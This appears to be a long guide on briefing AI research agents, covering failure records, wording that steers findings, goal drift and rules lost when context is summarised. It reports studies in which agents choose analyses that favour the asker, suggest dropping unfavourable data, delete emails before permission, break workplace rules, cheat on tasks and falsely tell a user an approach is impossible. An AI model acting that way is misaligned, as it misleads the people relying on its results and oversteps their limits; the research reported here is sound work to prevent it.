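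Labelling the solution as wrong didn't fix the problem. In a number puzzle, the models' new answers were still closer in structure to the wrong one than the answers they gave without seeing it were. Agents can also pick up drift from old transcripts, as happened in the simulated hedge fund.

This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that full logs are very useful. However, their agent kept the logs in files and opened selected parts, while Cheng and colleagues put whole wrong solutions into the prompt. This may be only part of the explanation, because the tasks and models also differed. Still, it seems sensible to put a short account of the failure in the brief and the logs in a folder the agent can search.

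### How a failure note can close a good direction

A failed experiment should count against a method only as much as the quality of the test justifies. Let *p* be the chance, before the test, that the method works. Let *s* be the chance that the test detects a method that works, and *f* the chance that it wrongly approves one that doesn't. If the test fails, the chance that the method works is:

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

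Suppose self-training has a 30% chance of producing a useful gain, and the false alarm rate is 5%. If a large experiment that would detect the gain 90% of the time finds none, that chance falls to about 4%. If a quick trial that would detect it only 40% of the time finds none, the chance is still about 21%, which may well justify another attempt. "We tried it and it failed" describes both results. The detector agent dismissed its six approaches based on tests that were more like the quick trial.

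A wrong diagnosis can do more damage than a weak test because it applies to experiments nobody has run. If the asker writes that "self-training doesn't work on models this small" when a faulty filter caused the failure, the agent may skip every version of the method.

*AgentOmnia* (2026) includes a prompt for diagnosing failed agents that guards against some of these mistakes. The prompt separates an agent's visible error, such as using the wrong order number, from the decision that led to it, such as checking only the first order. Its instructions also favor admitting uncertainty over guessing wrong.

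A list of failures can also be too long. Models follow instructions less reliably as the number of instructions grows, and an agent could easily miss the one entry that matters among forty about old runs. Ten runs that diverged at high learning rates can share one entry that gives the lowest rate at which training diverged. Ning and colleagues showed each agent only the current best result, a selection of recent trials, and a short list of ideas to avoid, which had either failed or made no measurable difference. They didn't test the effect of that list separately. An idea that made no measurable difference in a weak test probably shouldn't be on such a list.

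### What a failure record should contain

The record below describes last spring's attempt at the mathematics question. Its figures are invented.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| What we tried | In March, we trained the small model on its own filtered answers. We did one run, at a learning rate of 0.00001. |
| What happened | The score went from 65% to 64%. The filter kept only 900 of 7,000 answers. |
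| Probable cause | The filter rejected correct answers written as "12.0" when the answer key had "12". |
| Confidence | About 90%. We checked 50 rejected answers by hand, and 31 were correct. |
| What this rules out | This filter. The result says very little about self-training. |
| What is untested | A filter that compares numerical values, and any other learning rate. |
| When to try again | If a corrected filter keeps at least 4,000 answers. |
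| Evidence | The training log and all 7,000 answers are in the folder "march-run". |

Keeping the result separate from the probable cause lets the agent reject the explanation and still use the result. The confidence entry needs the reason as well as the number, because 90% confidence after checking 50 answers is better supported than 90% from memory. The condition for trying again lets the agent return to a failed method and sets a threshold to meet before using much computing time.

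The sample suggests that the condition can be met here. If 62% of the 6,100 rejected answers were correct, a better filter would recover about 3,800 of them and keep about 4,700 in total.

No published experiment has tested all of these entries together. The first three roughly match the descriptions and diagnoses in *FLARE*, and the limits on what the failure rules out resemble the lessons that Wei and colleagues stored. The confidence rating and the condition for trying again rest mainly on the reasoning above.

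The agent can often check the diagnosis before relying on it. Running a corrected filter over the saved answers would take minutes and require no training. Wei and colleagues' system lost 0.109 points when it couldn't run small pilot experiments, much more than when it didn't have the written lessons. A brief could add, "Check this cause with a quick test before you plan around it."

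## Can the wording of a brief steer the findings?

Explaining a brief's purpose can also reveal which answer the asker would like. In the mathematics example, the lab would save money if self-training worked, so the asker may well write "we hope it works". In experiments from 2026, wording like this changed some agents' conclusions even though the data stayed the same. The effect ranged from almost nothing to a near-complete reversal, depending on the model, whether the asker requested a particular result or only mentioned a belief, and probably how many analyses the agent could choose from.

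### Three routes to the expected answer

An agent may simply agree with the asker, which is one form of sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers use the term for everything from accepting a false claim to withholding criticism. If the small model's score rises by half a point, well within the usual variation, a sycophantic agent does a sound analysis but wrongly reports that self-training works.

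An agent may also look for faults only when the score falls. It then checks the answer filter, the prompt format and the training log until it finds one, but it reports a rise without further checks, even though the same faults could have caused it.

The agent may also run several defensible analyses and report the one that gives the expected result. For example, it could average all three seeds or leave out one that diverged, and use either of two prompt formats. Statisticians call this p-hacking when the aim is a p-value below 0.05. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect. With no real effect, one test has a 5% chance of giving a p-value that low, but the chance that at least one of 20 independent tests will is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real figure is lower, though still well above 5%. *Prompt-Hacking*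 (2025) describes a variant in which researchers reword the prompt until the output fits their hypothesis.

### "Determine whether" and "show that"

The simplest comparison of wordings is by Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*. They simulated prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged, and built in a post-merger price rise that averaged about 4% by the end. Fourteen models analysed the data. The neutral prompt began "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger." The others began "I want to show that", followed by a claim that hospitals did or did not raise prices.

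Among the most accurate models, asking them to show a rise generally increased their estimates, and asking them to show no rise pulled the estimates towards zero. The second effect was especially strong for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Allen and Peterson suggest that capable models know more ways to analyse data and are better at recognising what the user wants. However, they counted every conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero, so part of the shift may have come from the models' conclusions rather than their calculations. Stronger models have since replaced all four.

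Alizadeh and colleagues, whose replication tests are described earlier, examined estimates and conclusions separately. They gave Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) international survey data and the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy. They used three prompts. The first was neutral. The second told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces this support. The third asked it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The table shows how many of 20 runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

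| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 3 |
| Stated belief | 5 | 4 |
| Request for supporting results | 18 | 5 |

The request for supporting results hardly changed Claude Code's estimates. The share of estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, which could be chance. Alizadeh and colleagues mainly blame missing decision rules, such as a requirement that four of six outcomes be significant. Eleven of Claude Code's plans contained a rule under the neutral prompt, compared with eight under the leading prompt. But missing rules can't be the whole explanation, because 18 of the leading runs reported support and only 12 lacked a rule. At least six of the eight runs with a rule must therefore have reported support too.

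Claude Code was explicitly told to pick favourable results, and Codex largely resisted the same instruction. But Codex may be less robust elsewhere. A blog post, *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), describes a test, SocSci-Repro-Bench, in which a leading prompt raised Codex's accuracy on reproducible findings from 62.1% to 74.1% but cut its detection of findings that did not reproduce from 90% to 60%. The post is a second-hand account, but the pattern is plausible because a leading prompt can seem helpful when the asker happens to be right.

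Some real users ask for favourable results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps people analyse A/B tests, which compare versions of a product. Some users asked whether any seven-day period gave a significant result. In some sessions, the agent recommended removing the readings from unfavourable days. The operators now audit completed sessions for such requests and suggestions.

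### When the brief states only a belief

Stating a belief had little effect on either agent's conclusions in the immigration study. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) found much the same in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, which covered nearly 5,000 runs with four models and three datasets. Their five prompts ranged from suspicion that the hypothesis was false to an order to maximise the evidence for it by any means. The share of runs reporting support differed between these two extremes by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. But stating a belief that the hypothesis was true, rather than false, made only a modest difference. The prompt that stated a favourable belief also told the agent to follow sound practice, which may have limited its effect.

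A belief alone had a much larger effect in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026). The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 one short paragraph stating a belief and told it to analyse the data rigorously. For each of four questions, 20 agents received one belief and 20 received the opposing one. On the immigration question, the two groups' average estimates differed by 0.020, or 72% of the gap between human research teams with opposing views. A gap of 0.008 remained even after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures between countries and survey years.

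The studies probably disagree because of how many analyses each agent ran and what it had to report. Miao and colleagues had every agent fit 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then choose one to report. The two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round, diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and diverged further when they chose what to report. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from each run, so a favourable choice at the end would not have shown up. The AI models and prompts also differed between the studies, and nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, stating a hope is riskier in the brief for an overnight run of a hundred experiments than in a request for a single calculation.

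A biased search can look reasonable in the agents' notes. Two agents with opposing beliefs found nearly the same negative association between immigration and support for welfare. One treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support. The other suspected that differences between countries had caused it and decided to test that next. Either response could be right. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the final reports, and a majority of human reviewers approved 31 of 40 sampled reports. Reviewers who see only the final analysis can't tell what the agent tried and left out.

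### Beliefs that the asker never mentioned

Even with a neutral prompt, an agent may start with a view about the answer. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four agents 20,000 artificial health records and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The records were the same each time except that the exposure was labelled alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or "X". Before the test, all four models had rated alcohol the most likely cause and vaccination the least likely.

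In these data, the exposure increased the risk. An analysis that adjusted only for people's characteristics before the exposure found the effect, but adjusting for later doctor's visits and medication hid much of it. The table shows how many more commands the agents ran, on average, after first trying the correct analysis, and how often they ended up preferring the flawed one.

| Model | Further commands: alcohol | Further commands: vaccine | Preferred flawed analysis: alcohol | Preferred flawed analysis: vaccine |
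|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.08 | 4.48 | 6% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.96 | 19.24 | 0% | 8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.92 | 4.18 | 40% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.98 | 5.18 | 0% | 0% |

Claude and GLM worked longer when the correct analysis gave an answer they had considered unlikely. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since a surprising claim may warrant stronger evidence. To test this explanation, Yang made a second dataset in which the exposure was harmless but the flawed analysis made it look harmful. Gemini and GLM now preferred the flawed analysis in 12% and 20% of the alcohol runs, respectively, and never in the vaccine runs. That reversal is hard to explain as a consistent view about the right method. Claude never chose the flawed analysis in the second dataset, so the evidence for selective search is strong for some agents but mixed overall. GPT-5.6 Sol mostly resisted, but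 it too reported more manipulation when election data was labelled "Venezuela" rather than "United States".

For the mathematics question, an agent may already expect self-training to succeed because it has read many papers in which it does. Deleting "we hope it works" from the brief wouldn't remove that expectation.

### One sentence about the research area

Wording may also influence which question an agent studies. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had agents choose their own questions, and revised the instructions over 13 development runs. In run 10, the instructions specified computer science as the field. Nine of the agent's 15 candidate questions concerned computer systems, and it chose to study caches. For run 11, Fujimura removed the field and added a sentence suggesting societal problems and open data. Fourteen of the same model's 15 candidates then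 concerned societal problems, and it chose to study the monitoring of PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals, in drinking water.

Some shifts in the findings coincided with details of the brief that had little to do with the subject. When the instructions said that future research agents would read the work, 16 of Claude Opus 5.5's 19 candidates were about AI behaviour or research practice. In run 10, seven candidates concerned compression, storage, caching or removing duplicates. The instructions had set similar kinds of limits for the run itself, so the agent seems to have taken its topics from its working conditions.

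Fujimura stresses that these were not controlled comparisons. The instructions for run 11 also named new readers and told the agent not to derive topics from its resource limits, so any of these changes could have contributed. The versions of the instructions used in runs 10 and 11 were each run only once, and agents can produce different results even with identical instructions. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), AI agents reached different conclusions about the same task from the same data. Fujimura also classified the candidates and revised the instructions in response to earlier runs.

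The shift in run 11 was so large that it seems unlikely to be due to chance, especially since runs 9 and 10, with almost unchanged instructions about the area, had produced seven pairs of similar candidates. But isolating the effect of the added sentence would require changing only that sentence and running each version perhaps ten times in random order. Someone who didn't know which version produced each candidate would then need to classify them.

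### Stating the purpose without the preferred result

The writer of a brief can explain why the answer matters without indicating a preferred answer. They should name the decision and describe what each possible finding would change.

| Leading wording | More neutral wording |
|---|---|
| "Show that self-training improves the small model's mathematics." | "Determine whether self-training changes the small model's mathematics score, in which direction and by how much." |
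| "We hope this works, because human-written solutions are expensive." | "We are deciding whether to buy human-written solutions. If the gain is at least 2 points, we won't buy them. If it is clearly smaller, we will. If the result is unclear, we'll run a larger test." |
| "Find the settings where self-training helps." | "Compare the settings in the attached plan and report all of them, including those where the score fell." |
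| "Give me the best evidence that it works." | "Give the strongest evidence that it works and the strongest evidence that it doesn't, then say which is more convincing and why." |

The first pair follows the wording that Allen and Peterson tested. The others apply the same principle, but no experiment has compared them. Asking for evidence on both sides could encourage an agent to make a weak case sound credible, so the last request also asks for a judgement.

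Allen and Peterson suggest asking the same question in neutral, confirming and disconfirming forms. If the answers differ, the wording may be influencing them, but with only one run of each form, ordinary variation between runs could produce the same differences. They haven't shown that this check catches wrong results in practice.

### When the brief has to state the hypothesis

An agent can't test a specific claim unless it knows what the claim is. If the lab wants to know whether self-training raises the score by at least 2 points, the brief must include the technique, the direction and the threshold. The expected size of the effect also helps the agent decide how many seeds to run.

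Stating a hypothesis doesn't seem to cause the problem by itself. Every prompt in the immigration study included the hypothesis, yet only five of 40 runs with the neutral prompt supported it. The writer of a brief can therefore put "Test the claim that self-training raises the score by at least 2 points" without saying who believes it. The writer can also name a rival explanation, such as a gain from better formatting, and ask for an experiment that would distinguish the two.

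In exploratory work, the asker can often leave their hypothesis out of the brief. Someone who suspects that long problems cause most of the errors could first ask the agent what distinguishes the problems the model gets wrong. If the agent also points to length, its answer is more informative than if the brief had suggested length.

### Do fixed plans and second agents help?

Specifying more of the analysis has reduced the spread of results in some experiments. With GLM-5.2, Yang first stated exactly which effect to estimate, then added that the doctor's visits and medication came after the exposure. The difference in how often the agent found harm in the alcohol and vaccine runs fell from 88 percentage points to 72 and then 54. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team, most of the estimates were close to that team's. But when Miao and colleagues fixed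 only the quantity to estimate, agents with opposing beliefs still reached different results. None of these studies tested a complete plan against a leading prompt.

The timing of the plan matters too. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that a researcher can run and revise an analysis with a language model at once and repeatedly. The researcher could therefore find a favourable analysis and then register it as the plan. The paper proposes registering the analysis for the next model, before anyone can use that model. In the mathematics example, the asker could require a dated plan before anyone opens the final test problems. The locked predictions on the robot study's experiment cards served a similar purpose.

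Someone also has to check that the agent followed the plan. In one of Fujimura's later runs, an agent set a rule for interpreting its main result, then ignored the rule when it wrote the abstract. Control tests with scrambled data had produced changes as large as those from the real data. A reviewer from another model family, with access to all the records, caught the problem, and the agent withdrew the claim.

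No published experiment appears to have measured the benefit of a second agent that doesn't know the hypothesis. In Fujimura's system, a separate model criticised the candidate questions without seeing which one the research agent preferred. In all five evaluation runs, its comments changed how the agent compared or measured things, but never which question the agent chose. Bertran and colleagues' auditor, which read each run's full transcript, rejected more than half of the runs whose prompts asked for confirmation and just over a fifth of the others. These rejections narrowed the differences between prompts but didn't eliminate them.

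A second agent would also have its own expectations, as Yang's agents did. It may help to choose a model from another provider and not tell it which answers came from the trained model. The asker could call the two sets of answers A and B and ask which solves more problems.

Another approach is to rerun the analysis many times. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) argues that an agent's caution about p-hacking offers no statistical guarantee, and proposes replaying the agent to detect and correct selective reporting. Miao and colleagues instead have agents with different beliefs generate many defensible analyses, then see where the reported result falls among them. Their m-value is twice the share of analyses with results at least as extreme as the reported one, in the same direction. If 1.5% of the alternatives show a gain at least as large as the reported one, the m-value is 0.03. They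 generated and screened over 6,000 analyses of the immigration question, kept 4,392 and put the cost at about $100.

The m-value depends on which models and prompts produced the alternative analyses. A low value doesn't prove that a result is wrong, since the unusual analysis may be the only one that handled the data properly. But a low value does give the asker a good reason to find out why the agent chose that analysis.

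## Why do agents drift during long runs, and what keeps the brief in force?

Even a complete and neutrally worded brief guides an agent only while the agent can see it and applies it to the current task. Either can stop during a long run, and *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) treats these failures as different kinds of drift. In one, the goal is still in the context window, but the agent no longer connects it with its work. Pointing the agent back to the goal may then be enough. In the other, the goal is no longer in the context window, so someone has to put it back.

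### Agents that traded against their instructions

Later work on drift builds on *Technical Report*, which Rauno Arike and colleagues published in May 2025. They had an agent manage investments at a fictional firm with a single goal, such as keeping the portfolio's carbon emissions low. Each step represented three months of trading, and at each one the agent read the latest prices and bought or sold shares. In some runs, the agent received emails and news articles in favor of the opposite goal, such as higher profits, but no orders to change course. In others, the researchers instructed the agent to pursue profit first and return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size.

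The researchers sorted the companies into those that suited the goal and those that didn't, so they could score drift from the trades alone. One score compared how much of the available money the agent invested in suitable companies with and without the pressure. If it invested 80% without the pressure and 60% with it, its drift was 0.2. Another score measured the agent's failure to sell unsuitable shares it should have sold.

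All four models drifted in some settings. When the goal was profit and the researchers simply stated it in the instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted almost completely under pressure, with scores above 0.9 out of 1. In the runs with a temporary goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. These models are now very old, so the rates are only of historical interest, but two patterns may matter for research. First, agents failed to sell old shares more often than they bought the wrong new ones. Similarly, a research agent might stop collecting another model's solutions but leave the ones it already has in the training file. Second, drift under pressure fell significantly when the researchers bluntly added that the stated goal was the agent's only one and that it should ignore the other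 completely. They used this wording in all the runs with a temporary goal, where every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet still drifted substantially.

To find out why agents drifted, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Most drift scores fell a lot, so distance from the instructions explained little of the drift by itself. Next, they restored the original messages sent to the agent but replaced its replies with random characters. Drift scores rose with the number of these random replies in the context.

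Arike and colleagues conclude that agents increasingly copy patterns from their own history, though they call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not significant. The test with random characters is also a little odd, because an agent that copies nonsense can't trade and so gets the worst possible score without adopting a rival goal. Still, the explanation fits the earlier example of an agent that spends an afternoon repairing garbled text, since by evening its context holds hours of repair work and perhaps one page about the research question.

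### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

*Inherited Goal Drift* (March 2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models, this time with profit as the goal. All of them showed zero or almost zero drift through 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had GPT-4o mini work through the first 30 steps, during which it drifted, and gave its record to each newer model to continue for ten more. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. In a harder version, which began with 32 steps on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did.

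Most of the models that failed the harder version had identified the correct goal. They invested new money properly but kept the unsuitable shares they had inherited. So an agent that can state its goal may still not be following it.

The effect varied between tasks. When the agents had to rank patients in a simulated emergency room, most recovered from the weaker agent's mistakes. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than trading does. They ran each trading condition only ten times, and stronger models have since replaced all the ones they tested.

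Given these results, even a better model may continue the drift if someone restarts a failed run the easiest way, by reloading the old log and telling the agent to carry on. This is another reason to restart from the original brief and a short failure record.

If the new agent has to continue from the log, the brief should specify which existing work to undo. The trading experiment gives this some support. When the instructions stated that the budget included shares the agent already held, GPT-5 mini went from partial to consistent recovery. The other models improved slightly or not at all.

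### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Users sometimes spread a brief over many messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one problem, the model had to work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asked only how long until the boy was ready, then added at most one fact per message.

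Across six kinds of task, 15 models scored an average of 39% lower when the instructions were split across several messages. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message, scores fell by only about 5%, so the rewording involved in splitting the instructions explains little of the loss. The models' best attempts got somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. The models often answered before they had all the facts and then built on the wrong answer.

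The researchers also tried repeating the earlier pieces with two of the models. The table shows average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks.

| How the instructions arrived | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in the original wording | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece at a time | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One at a time, with everything repeated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
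| One at a time, with everything so far repeated each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |

Repeating everything at the end recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss, and repeating it along the way recovered less than a fifth. Both worked much less well than a single complete message with no earlier attempts in the context.

Newer studies have found the same effect in other models, though its size varies. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested ten models on five sets of questions and found an average loss of 17%. Letting the models look up documents improved their answers but didn't remove the gap. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reproduced the loss on mathematics problems and recovered part of it by deleting the model's own earlier replies. In the trading experiments, too, the agents' own history seemed to cause much of the trouble.

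The weakness may be fading. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training a model to answer split instructions as it would answer complete ones can close much of the gap. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) lists other methods that reduced the loss, including resetting the context and stating the user's intent explicitly. None of these studies gives a rate for the strongest models of late 2026.

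Additions are safer when they leave earlier work valid. When Laban and colleagues had models translate a document two sentences at a time, the scores hardly changed, because each new piece left the earlier translation valid. Asking for one extra chart at the end of a research report is probably safe too. A new rule about which data the agent may train on is riskier because it can invalidate hours of work, which is also why late corrections lose value.

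### What a summary leaves out

Most of the text in a long run comes from tools. Anthropic suggests three ways to keep tool results from piling up: summarising the history, deleting old results that the agent could fetch again, and keeping notes outside the context window. It is less clear whether tool results weaken a brief just by surrounding it. The single-token test suggests that length alone does little harm, but one repeated token is much easier to ignore than pages of plausible search results. McMillan's coding agents did follow their comment rule slightly less often as a session went on.

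There is much better evidence that a brief loses force when the scaffold replaces the history with a summary, which developers call compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before the summary. When the user sent a message such as "continue" after the summary, the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the instruction to wait was missing from the summary.

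Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine workplace rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule that was still in view, but after one summary they broke the rules in 30% of trials, the same average rate. Further tests make it fairly clear that the cause was summaries leaving the rules out. Chen had a judge model check the summaries for five of the models, and these agents never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but broke 38% of those it had dropped. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of trials when Chen deleted it from a summary by hand, and in none when he put it back.

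When Chen reduced the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of trials after reading its own summaries and in 53% after reading DeepSeek's.

Summaries drop some kinds of instructions more often than others. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 269 instructions from real programming sessions. The next summary left out 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. In Chen's tests, violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, but by only 6 for general safety norms, which models tend to follow anyway. A ban on other models' solutions is a local rule that an agent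 could not reconstruct from its training.

Repeated summaries make the loss worse. Most agents write each summary from the previous one, so each round can only discard more, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out. Salle and colleagues gave agents large programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two by the tenth, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. The models differed a lot, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73.

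This often didn't show in the agents' scores. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, more frequent summarising made no measurable difference to performance on three sets of long tasks, including replicating published research. The agents could recover the goal and their progress from their files, but the rules existed only in the prompt. Missing rules can't explain every violation, because in the programming runs where agents cheated, they started cheating before the first summary.

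### Putting the brief back

The simplest remedy is to repeat the rules after each summary. The table shows how often agents broke them in the two experiments that tested this.

| Task | Rule in view | After a summary | After a summary, with the rule repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting emails for deletion | 0% | 30% | 13% |
| Nine workplace tasks | 0% | 30% | 0% |

The repeated rule may have been less effective in the email experiment because the summary could also change the task. In one session, the summary described the job as deleting promotional emails, which contradicted the instruction to wait. Restoring the rule alone may not be enough if the summary misstates the goal, so restoring the whole brief seems better.

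Wang and colleagues also built a program that collects the user's constraints separately and attaches them to every summary. The program kept more than 90% of the constraints in tests that included long research sessions. Ordinary methods kept 17% on average, although that figure includes two crude methods that kept nothing. GPT-5.4 mini, the strongest summariser in the study, kept between 7% and 98%, depending on the type of session.

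Where a rule appears also matters. Chen found no loss when the rule was in the system prompt, which many scaffolds don't summarize. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule came from a user's message, 45 when it came from stored memory, and 33 when it came from a tool.

This last figure matters to anyone who keeps a brief in a file, because an agent usually opens files with a tool, and the scaffold may summarise the contents along with everything else. Reading the brief once at the start gives little protection. The agent has to read it again after every summary, and ideally the scaffold reloads it automatically. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), OpenAI's Codex CLI puts the initial context back after summarising, and another coding agent has the model check whether the summary has lost anything critical.

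Saving the complete history in a file doesn't replace rereading the brief. Salle and colleagues saved the history and told the agents where to find it, but performance didn't improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score for replicating research fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They didn't report whether the file kept the rules in force. A one-page brief is much easier to reread than a full history, and rereading 1,000 tokens after each of thirty summaries adds only 30,000 tokens to a run that may use millions.

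### Changing the brief during a run

Sometimes the brief has to change. In one test from *Inherited Goal Drift*, models pursued profit for 15 steps, and the researchers then rewrote the goal in the original instructions without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

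An asker who quietly edits the brief file could cause the same problem, because the agent's whole history still serves the old version. Sending the change only as a message is risky as well. Laban and colleagues found that models give too much weight to the first and last messages of a conversation, so a correction sent in the middle may fade. The asker can do both, by adding a dated amendment to the file and telling the agent to read it. For the mathematics example, it might look like this:

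> Amendment, 4 March, 21:40. This replaces rule 2. The folder "gsm-clean" contains 40 test problems, listed in "leaked.txt". Do not train on them. Remove them from every training file you have made, and retrain any model that was trained on them.

The date shows which instruction is newer. Naming the old rule keeps the two rules from conflicting, and such a conflict can make GPT-6 Astra pause. The last sentence addresses drift through inaction, because without it an agent might clean only the files it makes from then on. No published experiment seems to have compared amendments like this with silent edits or ordinary messages.

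### Notes and checkpoints

A summary can also lose decisions that the agent made itself. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) examines a programming session in which an agent had found a way to do exactly what the user wanted. The scaffold summarised the history before the agent had built anything. The agent then produced a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible.

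Woolford and Suzuki reran the session from just before the summary, 35 times with each of three methods of shortening the history. The agent kept to its decision about twice as often with the method that preserved all its visible comments word for word as with either of the other two. It kept to its decision in all 15 runs where the history wasn't shortened. This is one case, and the researchers designed the most successful method themselves, but a test with a second model gave a similar result.

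The obvious precaution is for a research agent to record each important decision in a notes file as soon as it makes it, with the reason and the alternatives it ruled out. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a similar approach, in which the main agent saved its plan to external memory at the start because the software cut off any context beyond 200,000 tokens. The agent also summarised each finished phase before starting the next. Anthropic doesn't report how much each step helped on its own.

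The agent's notes should stay separate from the brief. If the agent can rewrite the brief, a mistaken guess may look like the asker's instruction. Woolford and Suzuki cite evidence that agents' summaries can introduce permissions nobody gave, and that agents have then acted on them.

Checkpoints can catch drift that reminders fail to prevent. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a plan doesn't ensure that the agent follows it, and that a check at the end may find the problem only after a lot of wasted work. If drift is equally likely to begin at any moment in a twelve-hour run, a perfect check at the end would find it, on average, six hours after it began. Perfect checks every three hours would reduce that average to an hour and a half.

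Real checks are less reliable, because drift develops through steps that each look reasonable. Asking the agent whether it is still on track is probably too weak a test, since many of the trading agents knew the right goal but held the wrong shares. A better checkpoint would compare the work with the brief. In the mathematics example, the agent could list the source of every training file and explain how its current experiment would help the lab decide whether to buy human-written solutions.

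A second agent that sees only the brief and the current files might do this better, since it has no history of drift to copy. *Learning to Steer* trains a separate agent to detect and correct drift during the run.

### Starting again from one brief

When an agent has gone badly off course, starting a new conversation may work better than correcting it again. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation. In their tests, a single message containing all the pieces did almost as well as the original instruction, which supports starting again with everything in one message. They didn't test messages that the model had consolidated itself.

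A consolidated brief is a kind of summary, so it could lose the same rules. The asker should check it against the original brief and every amendment, looking especially for bans and instructions about how to work. It should state the current rules without the history of how they changed.

The new agent also needs the results that are still valid, or it will spend hours reproducing them. The asker can point it to the verified data, the working code and the failure records. The asker should leave out any conclusion the old agent reached after it drifted, or mark it as unchecked.

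Planning such breaks in advance may help. Wang and colleagues found that summaries of short contexts kept far more constraints than summaries of long ones, about 90% at 10,000 tokens in one type of session. A twelve-hour project could therefore run as four stages, each starting with the brief and a short handover. Each break would lose some useful detail, and nobody has measured whether research agents do better overall this way.

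### Briefing sub-agents

Many research systems have a lead agent that divides the question among sub-agents, each with its own context window. This can protect the brief by keeping long search results out of the lead agent's context. In an example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a sub-agent reads a customer's full order history and passes on only 50 to 100 tokens. But a sub-agent may receive only what the lead agent passes on, so the brief's purpose and rules can also be lost in that handoff.

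In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent at first gave very short assignments, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, and two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. The lead agent couldn't steer its sub-agents while they worked, so it couldn't correct the misunderstanding until they had finished. Anthropic concluded that every sub-agent needs four things, shown here with examples for the mathematics question.

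| What the sub-agent needs | Example |
|---|---|
| An objective | Find out whether published gains from self-training on GSM8K remain when the prompt format is the same before and after |
| An output format | A table with the model, both scores, the prompt format and the number of seeds |
| Guidance on tools and sources | Use the papers and their code, and ignore news articles and summaries |
| Clear boundaries | Cover only models trained on their own solutions, because another agent is covering training on a stronger model's solutions |

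This list is based on Anthropic's experience building the system, and the company published no test of the individual parts. The list also omits the larger goal. A sub-agent that knows the lab is deciding whether to buy human-written solutions might report a paper that compares the two directly, even though nobody asked for one. The lead agent should also copy any rules that apply to the sub-agent word for word, since they could be lost in a paraphrase.

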